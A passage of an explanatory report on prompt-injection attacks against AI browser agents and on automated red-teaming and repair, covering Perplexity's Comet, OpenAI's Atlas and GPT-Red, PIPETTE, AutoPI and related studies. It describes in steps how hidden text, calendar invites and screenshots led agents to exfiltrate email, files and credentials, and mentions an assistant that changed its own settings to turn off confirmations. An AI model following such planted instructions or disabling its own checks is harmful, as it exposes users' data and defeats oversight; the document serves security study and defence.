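Perplexity knew about this danger before it released the browser. In April 2025 it hired the security firm Trail of Bits, whose testers began by mapping how the assistant's tools moved data between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. They then built several attacks in which the user asked for a summary of a page and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to whoever controlled that page.

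Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) sorts the planted text by what it posed as: directions for summarising, a security check, system instructions or a message from the user. One attack contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the text as fraudulent and did not act on it. A developer who had retested with only the corrected version would have wrongly concluded that the assistant could resist the attack.

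Trail of Bits recommended assigning separate levels of trust to the system prompt, the user's messages and outside content. It also advised limiting what the assistant could access and regularly testing it against a library of known attacks. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits' account, published ten months after the work, does not describe the repairs or report a retest.

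### Two reports, each with an incomplete first fix

After the launch, outside researchers took over much of the public testing. The table lists the dates for the two reports with the most complete timelines.

| Step | Hidden comment (Brave) | Local files (Zenity Labs) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers report the flaw | 25 July 2025 | 22 October 2025 |
| Perplexity makes its first fix | 27 July | 23 January 2026 |
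| Researchers find the fix incomplete | 28 July | 27 January |
| Perplexity makes another fix | No date given | 11 February |
| The attack appears to be blocked | 13 August | 13 February |
| Days from report to apparent success | 19 | 114 |
| What researchers found later | Comet was still open to this kind of attack | No further bypass reported |

Brave makes a competing browser and was developing a similar assistant when its researchers examined Comet. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack that began with a Reddit comment in which a spoiler tag hid the planted text from readers. When the user clicked a button to summarise the page, the assistant looked up the user's email address, asked Perplexity for a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment. Anyone who saw the reply in time could have taken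 over the user's Perplexity account.

Browsers normally stop one website from reading another, but that rule did not help here because the assistant opened each site with the user's own access.

Perplexity made its first fix within two days. Brave's researchers found it incomplete the next day and sent Perplexity more details. Their test on 13 August suggested that the problem was solved, and they published their findings on 20 August. They later added a note that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack and that they had reported it again. The researchers do not describe Perplexity's changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it blocked particular wordings or made a more general change.

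The attack worked much like those in the April audit. A request for a summary led the assistant to open Gmail and then send data to a place the attacker could read. Three months after the audit, a stranger's text could still make the assistant open the user's mailbox, though Polley's statement may be accurate about the exact attacks that Trail of Bits reported.

### Perplexity disputes some findings

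Perplexity did not accept every report. In August 2025, LayerX reported an attack that used a crafted link to make the assistant send out private information. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* says Perplexity allegedly saw "no security impact" and marked the reports "not applicable". After another security company published its findings that October, Perplexity raised the flaw's classification, according to ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025).

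Perplexity argued hardest against a report from the security firm SquareX about an interface in one of Comet's built-in extensions. SquareX said anyone who broke into Perplexity's website could use the interface to gain access to users' devices. In TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*, a Perplexity spokesperson called the report "entirely false". He said a person, not the assistant, had to turn on developer mode and carry out the work. If he was right, SquareX had described something a user could be talked into doing, which is a different problem from a web page taking over the assistant.

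Brave's researchers reported another flaw in Comet on 1 October. Comet let users take a screenshot and ask questions about it. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack that hid an instruction in faint blue letters on a yellow background. People could barely see the text, but the assistant read and followed it. A filter that checks only a page's text would have missed the instruction. The researchers published 20 days after reporting the flaw, and their timeline does not include a fix. Willison (2025) noted that it was unclear whether anyone had fixed it.

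### The agent loses access to local files

The next round led to a different sort of repair. Researchers at Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, sent a calendar invitation with ordinary meeting details at the top and instructions for Comet far below. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, it followed a link to the researchers' website, which led it to files on the user's computer. Comet then put the contents of one file into a web address and opened that address, which sent the contents to the researchers.

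Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* explains how the researchers made the attack reliable. They extracted Comet's system prompt and copied the format it used to mark internal reminders. This supports the GOV.UK team's judgement that prompts are useful to attackers, and shows that keeping a prompt out of a public repository may not keep it secret. The researchers also wrote part of their text in Hebrew, which they found made it easier to get past Comet's defences.

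Comet had some warnings, but in one version of the attack the warning appeared after the data had left the computer, and in a version that ran in the background no warning appeared.

Perplexity reproduced the attack, rated it critical and worked with the researchers on a block in the browser's code that stopped the agent from opening local files. The block compared addresses too literally. According to a timeline reproduced in the forum post *PerplexedBrowser*, Zenity bypassed it by adding the prefix that tells a browser to display a page's source code. Perplexity began addressing the bypass the same day. TechRepublic's *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files* reports the same sequence of patch, bypass and second patch.

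The bypass came from an ordinary programming mistake, similar to the one in VS Code's address check. Testing every way of writing a local address could have caught it.

The block on local files does not protect everything else the assistant can reach. Zenity also showed how an attacker could take over a user's account with the password manager 1Password. In March 2026 The Decoder reported that Perplexity and 1Password had released fixes, but that users had to turn some on, which left the default settings exposed. The exposed settings were probably those for the password manager, since Zenity had confirmed the block on local files.

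### What happened later in 2026

In June 2026 LayerX reported that it had tricked Perplexity's Comet and five other AI browsers and add-ons by presenting the attack as a game. The agents copied login credentials from a code repository where the user was logged in and sent them to the researchers. The test used a harmless file. According to LayerX, Perplexity closed its report without acting (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

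The block on local files would not have helped, because the repository was a website. Like two earlier attacks, this one used a redirect. The April 2025 audit used a harmless-looking page that redirected the assistant to Gmail, Zenity's website redirected it to local files, and LayerX's redirected it to the repository. Perplexity could make the browser stop and ask the user whenever a redirect takes the agent from a stranger's page to a private account. This check would need exceptions for normal login pages, but it would not depend on what the attacker tells the agent. Brave and LayerX both recommended a similar check, requiring the user's approval before the agent does anything sensitive.

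The most recent Comet finding concerns a different attack route, browser extensions. In September 2026, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that a malicious extension could manipulate the agents in Comet, Chrome, Edge and other browsers. The attack depends on the extension being installed in the user's browser, so changes to how Comet reads web pages would not necessarily stop it.

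Perplexity has meanwhile put a lot of work into filters. It built a detector called BrowseSafe and argued that existing tests were too simple because they relied on obvious commands, while real websites are long and messy (The Decoder, *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*). In October 2026, several of its staff and university researchers published a larger study, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They collected suspicious pages that a deployed browser agent, presumably Comet, had read over almost 13 months. The agent already used a classifier and 25 text patterns to look for injections.

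Three AI models then judged whether each page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. They found 58,036 such pages, about 150 a day. The classifier alone had flagged roughly 603,000 pages. If the judges were right, nearly nine in ten of those flags or more were false alarms, even after allowing for duplicates, as would be expected when attacks are rare.

Chen and colleagues also tested seven general models as agents. The injections they had collected worked on at most 4% of tasks when replayed unchanged. A program that rewrote the injections, with up to 64 attempts and feedback from each failure, succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 95% against Kimi K2. These figures do not measure Comet's security, because the tests did not include its other protections.

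The same study found that recognising an attack and resisting it are separate abilities. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack when asked only to classify it. A separate filter can use this ability to recognise attacks, but its warning has to come earlier than the one Zenity's researchers saw in Comet.

### How the two histories compare

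| | GOV.UK Chat | Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested it | Government colleagues, AISI and a formal security assessment | A hired firm before launch, then mostly outside researchers |
| Who could use it between rounds | Invited users, in pilots with set limits | Users of a released browser |
| Main documented changes | Filters on questions and answers, and private prompts | Unspecified early fixes, a block in code and better detectors |
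| Who published the findings | The team that built it, without details of attacks | Mostly the testers, often with full demonstrations |
| Likely harm from a successful attack | A bad answer | Stolen mail, files or accounts |

GDS could choose when to let more people in. It decided on its output filter four months before the web pilot opened, and closed pilots gave it time to adjust. Perplexity was repairing a product already in use. Its quickest fix took two days and was incomplete, while its block on local files took nearly four months and has had no reported bypass since. This sample is too small to show that slower fixes are better. A check in code may have been the right repair for local files, but no single check covers everything a summary might lead the assistant to do.

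It is also unclear how much publicity helped. Perplexity made its first fix two weeks before Brave's researchers announced that they would publish. Two days after the announcement, the researchers found that the attack appeared to be blocked, but they do not say when Perplexity made the change. The threat of publication may have sped up the work, or the fix may have been nearly finished already.

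The difference in publicity may make Comet look worse than a fair comparison would. Researchers usually publish their successful attacks on a browser but not their failed ones. Several of the testers also sell security products, and Brave makes a rival browser. GDS chose what to release about its own assistant, and nobody outside government has published a comparable set of attacks on it. Users of either product may also have been harmed, or protected, in ways these accounts don't record.

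Neither history shows how much any single change achieved, because nobody has published results for the same attacks before and after each change. The models also changed. GDS moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's, so some of its improvement could have come from that switch rather than from its filters.

GDS's record may also become a less useful guide to its own product, because the team is experimenting with agents that act on users' behalf. If GOV.UK Chat could fill in a benefit claim or change someone's address, a successful attack could do much more than produce a bad answer, and 508 blocked jailbreaks would be weak evidence that it was safe to use.

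## How much of the cycle can be automated?

In the work on the timber contract, a tester found the attack, a developer proposed a rule about recipients, and the head of purchasing accepted the remaining risk. Software can now do much of the work of finding attacks, sometimes better than people can. It can do parts of the work of fixing them, mainly when the fix is to retrain a model or when a test can show whether a patch worked. So far, it has contributed little to deciding what a company is willing to lose.

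### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

In December 2025 OpenAI described a five-step loop for finding and fixing prompt injection vulnerabilities in its Atlas browser. The company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser's agent. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

1. The attacker model drafts an injection, such as an email for the agent to find in the user's inbox.
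2. A simulator runs the agent as if it had read the email, and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker model revises the email and tries again, several times over, before it submits a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, concentrating on the attacks that still work, so that the agent learns to ignore them and carry on with the user's task. This is adversarial training.
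5. OpenAI uses the traces to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards around the model.

The trace gives the attacker model much more information than a pass or fail result would. Outsiders lack this advantage because OpenAI does not show them the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI reports that its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

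OpenAI released the retrained agent to all Atlas users but gave no success rates from before and after, so outsiders cannot tell how much the retraining helped. The fifth step looks much less automatic than the others, since OpenAI says only that the traces reveal opportunities for improvement. Some of the protection still depends on users. OpenAI advises them to keep the agent logged out of accounts that a task doesn't need, to read confirmation requests carefully, and to avoid telling the agent to do whatever their emails call for.

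### Training the attacker and its targets together

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's next system, which uses self-play to train both sides at once. An attacker model practises on a group of defender models while they learn to resist it.

Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as researching a question on the web, and one place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as a search result or the body of an email. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and then submits one attack. Software rejects any attack that breaks the rules, for example by altering something an outsider could not reach, and GPT-Red earns nothing for it. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the task, so it cannot do well by refusing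 to work.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of tricks. When there were several defenders with different weaknesses, the attacker had to look for each one's weakness. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine models and tried each successful attack on the other eight, many did not work.

The training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Application teams could not train at that scale, but they may benefit from the results.

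OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares GPT-Red with human testers. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from a public prompt injection contest and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1, an older model. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

Not all of this comes from GPT-Red's special training. GPT-5.5, which had no such training, roughly matched the humans when it had to write attacks without testing them, and did much better once it could test drafts on the target. The contest also supplied the scenarios and the attacker's goals. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not always better than people, who may think of situations or kinds of attack that it would miss. In the furniture company's case, someone first had to notice that a stranger could write to the assistant.

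GPT-Red also attacked a real application, a vending machine business that an agent from the company Andon Labs runs in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. For the price cut, it sent a message with fake details that made it seem to come from a trusted administrator. Ordinary code that checked the sender's login would probably have stopped this, however persuasive the message was. Repairing the shop was a separate job from finding the attacks. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were still being tested in July.

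### How much more resistant did GPT-5.6 become?

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train several previous models. The results vary considerably from test to test.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| Text that imitates the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
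| New GPT-Red attacks in the contest scenarios (indirect) | Under 4% succeeded |
| Contestants' own attacks, replayed | None succeeded, after a person corrected one grading error |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task absent from training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

The first figure is the most striking, but it is the least relevant to Priya because it covers attacks that the user types. The last row is a better guide to attacks unlike those in training. Some of the apparent failures in that row are grading errors, and Wallace and colleagues say such errors can keep any model from a perfect score.

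GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks and most of the test attacks, so another attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. The BrowseSafe++ study gives some reason to expect this. GPT-5.5 had also trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, but the study later successfully attacked it on 65% of tasks by rewriting injections from real web pages.

OpenAI checked whether GPT-5.6 had become safer simply by refusing more, and found its normal abilities unaffected. The tests in the contest scenarios left out the safeguards that surround the model in a product, so real attackers should succeed less often. But GPT-Red has had less training on attacks in images, which matter because of attacks like Brave's screenshot attack on Comet, and on attacks spread over several messages.

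### When a stronger attacker produces a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it makes sense to train a model on attacks from whichever attacker succeeds most often. The researchers used two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both learn by reinforcement learning. They ran each against two small open models on 560 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, kept all the successful attacks, and trained the models to resist them.

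PISmith broke 68.75% of the pairs at least once against Qwen3-4B, and RL-Hammer broke 33.39%. PISmith also produced more successful attacks to train on, 7,132 to RL-Hammer's 4,282. The researchers then tested the trained models on 40 new pairs with three attacks not used in training. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best. "Copying" means training the model to repeat what it did on the same task without an attack. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attacker.

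| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four rows. But each of the 40 pairs is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the two older attackers differ by only one or two pairs in every row except the first. The experiment is good evidence that a higher success rate does not guarantee better training data, but weaker evidence that it makes the data worse.

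The likely explanation is that an attacker rewarded for each success keeps reusing a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Training a model on a thousand versions of that claim may teach it to resist only that trick. RL-Hammer had tried rewarding variety in wording, but its attacker earned the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

Damianakis and Psounis found the same narrowing when they counted techniques instead of successes. An attacker called Climbing the Hill broke 84.1% of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, using 21 of the 34 techniques on their list. Their own system, AutoPI, broke 42.9% but used 31. AutoPI prompts a language model to write one injection for each of 132 more detailed techniques, then revises the failed ones using a judge's comments.

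The AutoPI paper does not train a defender on its attacks, so nobody knows whether their wider range would give a better defence. It does cite a study in which narrow training data did harm, as adding attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### Rewarding a new trick instead of new wording

PIPETTE gives its attacker an extra reward for strategies it has not used before. When an attack works, a language model describes how the text led the agent away from the user's task. The software turns these descriptions into lists of numbers and looks for a small set of basic strategies that, in combination, account for most of them. This set is the dictionary. For each new attack, the software picks out the closest entries, and another language model rates how fully they explain it. The extra reward is

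success × (1 − share explained),

where success is 1 or 0 and the share explained runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a new attack claims, in fresh words, that Priya's task is finished. If the dictionary explains it completely, the extra reward is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. An attack that disguises its instruction as an item on a to-do list, before the dictionary has any such entry, might score 0.25 for the share explained and earn 0.75. A strange message that fails earns nothing, so the attacker cannot profit from nonsense.

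The software rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals. It keeps the old entries because the attacker could otherwise collect the reward by returning to a trick it had dropped.

Training also had to preserve the defender's ability to do ordinary tasks. Copying had made Llama-3.1-8B more resistant, but after training on RL-Hammer's attacks the model completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%. He et al. suggest that a model trained this way may refuse or stop whenever a harmless document contains text phrased as an instruction.

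PIPETTE's defender learns to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool output contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves something the user asked for. During training, the software also scores individual words. It compares how likely each word would be if the model were given a note to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if the note were to obey it, and rewards words that are more likely with the first note. With this training, the Llama model completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before.

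The full method also did well against attackers that revised their injections. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the stronger of two such attackers succeeded on 92.5% of the 40 pairs before training and 10% after. It had about 250 attempts per pair and wrote its injections with a small model, so an attacker with more attempts or a larger model might do better. PIPETTE also makes only one pass, in which it finds attacks on the original model and trains against them. It does not then search for weaknesses that the training created. Its attacker also collected more successful attacks than either rival, so variety may not account for the whole improvement.

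### Can software write the patch?

A company that rents its model needs changes to prompts and code instead. For ordinary software, coding agents already propose and check such changes. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the agent edits the code and a separate program compiles it, replays the input that caused the crash, and runs the project's existing tests. If a check fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again, for up to 150 turns. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) cites a benchmark on which leading agents were notably better at patching flaws than at exploiting them.

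Flaws that pass through a language model seem to be harder to repair automatically. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined patches that coding agents wrote for such flaws. Depending on the agent, 27.1% to 44.4% of the failed attempts kept the application working but did not fully block the attack. Another 11.3% to 24.8% stopped the attack by breaking something the application was supposed to do. These are shares of the failures, so they do not measure how often the agents succeeded.

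The agents often made superficial fixes, such as blocking certain keywords in a database query the model had written. The bank's engineers made the same mistake when they blocked one word. An agent asked to repair Priya's assistant might likewise block the phrase in the delivery notice and leave the email tool unchanged.

A better description of why an attack worked may help. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attacks coding agents and records why each attack worked, what condition made it possible and what evidence would prove the explanation wrong. In one example, six routine edits to a project's settings together removed its security scan. Storing the six messages would help only if someone tried the same edits again, while the recorded cause, that harmless-looking edits can jointly remove a control, also covers other edits.

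The system has to state its explanation before it tests the attack, so it cannot invent one to fit the result. It accepts an explanation only after at least three confirmations, including a successful attack, and only if

(confirmations + 1) ÷ (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6.

Three confirmations in four tests give 4/6, or 0.67, which is enough. Three in five give 4/7, or 0.57, which is not.

Patches aimed at the recorded conditions lowered the success rate on one set of attacks by 41.11 percentage points, 14.44 points more than the best general defence. The system's attacks had worked about 76% of the time on that set, so if the reduction is measured from that rate, about 35% still worked after patching. These attacks came from a dishonest user over several messages, so the result could be different for instructions planted in an email.

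Some automatic patches are meant to be temporary. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for injections already hidden in the material an agent reads. The system writes realistic requests, such as one to list recent unread mail, and checks whether the agent's behaviour reveals a planted instruction. When it finds one, a language model applies a temporary patch, which may add the instruction to a blacklist in the system prompt, restrict the tool that fetched it or cut off the source.

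The patch stops the search from finding the same injection again, so the search moves on to others. In one test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, PI-Hunter found 83% of the compromised sources, while an agent searching without this method found 26%. The researchers say they propose no lasting fixes. The furniture company could use such patches as quick blocks while it tests the assistant, but permanently cutting off the mailbox would leave Priya without a mail assistant.

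For now, a coding agent would probably help the company most with problems like the one in the email tool. The developers can give the agent the script that sends the contract to a stranger, a set of deceptive addresses and a test that Priya can still reply to suppliers. If the patch passes, they have good evidence that it works. Revising the system prompt is harder to automate. The agent would need hundreds of runs to tell a real improvement from luck, and each revision might fit the prompt more closely to the stored attacks.

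### What the furniture company gains when its supplier retrains

The company pays nothing for the training and may only have to select the new model. The timber attack originally worked in three out of ten attempts, so an attacker had a better than even chance of succeeding within two tries. If a retrained model cut the rate to 4%, the attacker would need 17 independent tries for an even chance, since 0.96¹⁷ is about 0.5. An employee or a monitoring system is much more likely to notice 17 strange emails than two.

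An attack that gets through can still do as much harm as before, and the supplier's tests don't cover the application's own mailbox, documents or system prompt.

Retraining a model to resist one kind of injection can also make it more vulnerable to another. Damianakis and Psounis cite an Anthropic report in which early versions of a model that had learned to recognise injections in tool results became more likely to follow instructions planted in text the user pasted in. Priya might well paste a supplier's message into the chat and ask for a translation, so the company should add pasted text to its regression tests before it switches models.

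A team that runs an open model could do its own adversarial training, and PIPETTE worked on models small enough for many companies to run. Most application teams would probably get more from automating the search for attacks. AutoPI does this without training or access to the model's internals. Against a model on the researchers' own machines, it used about 0.6 seconds of GPU time per attempt. A company would have to write a little code to connect AutoPI to its assistant, and would pay its supplier for each run.

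### Decisions that still need a person

Tests of ordinary tasks stop a program from reducing successful attacks by removing the email tool, but someone has to choose those tests and decide how much failure is acceptable. If nobody tests replies to new suppliers, a patch that blocks those replies can still pass every test.

It can be hard to predict how much a defence will reduce an agent's completion of ordinary tasks. Damianakis and Psounis tested three defences that limit what an agent can do, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, and found that they lowered completion by 18 to 32 percentage points. In the AutoDojo tests on other models, Progent and ROPE had lowered it by at most 7 points. Software can measure the loss for Priya's department, but it can't determine whether her colleagues should accept it.

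People also have to define harm. GPT-Red works towards goals that people give it, such as stealing data or running untrusted code. If a company never lists changing an order's delivery date as a goal, it may never learn that an attacker can do it.

OpenAI automates more of this work than most, but it still plans to use human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red. For GPT-5.6, it also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again.

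The furniture company could sort proposed changes by what they might cost if they are wrong.

| Proposed change | Who could release it |
|---|---|
| A new attack for the stored tests | Software |
| A retrained filter | Software, if false positives stay below a limit that the purchasing department has agreed |
| A new system prompt | A developer, after repeated attacks and ordinary tasks |
| A narrower permission | The developer who owns the tool, with someone from the department that loses the function |
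| A wider permission or a new tool | The same two people, after a tester has tried to misuse it |

The coding agent that writes a patch should not be able to approve it or edit the tests it must pass. VS Code's assistant could once change the settings that restricted it, and a prompt injection used that ability to turn off the confirmations. A coding agent that reads bug reports from strangers is vulnerable to the same kind of attack. An attacker could plant a report with instructions to add an address to the list of approved suppliers.
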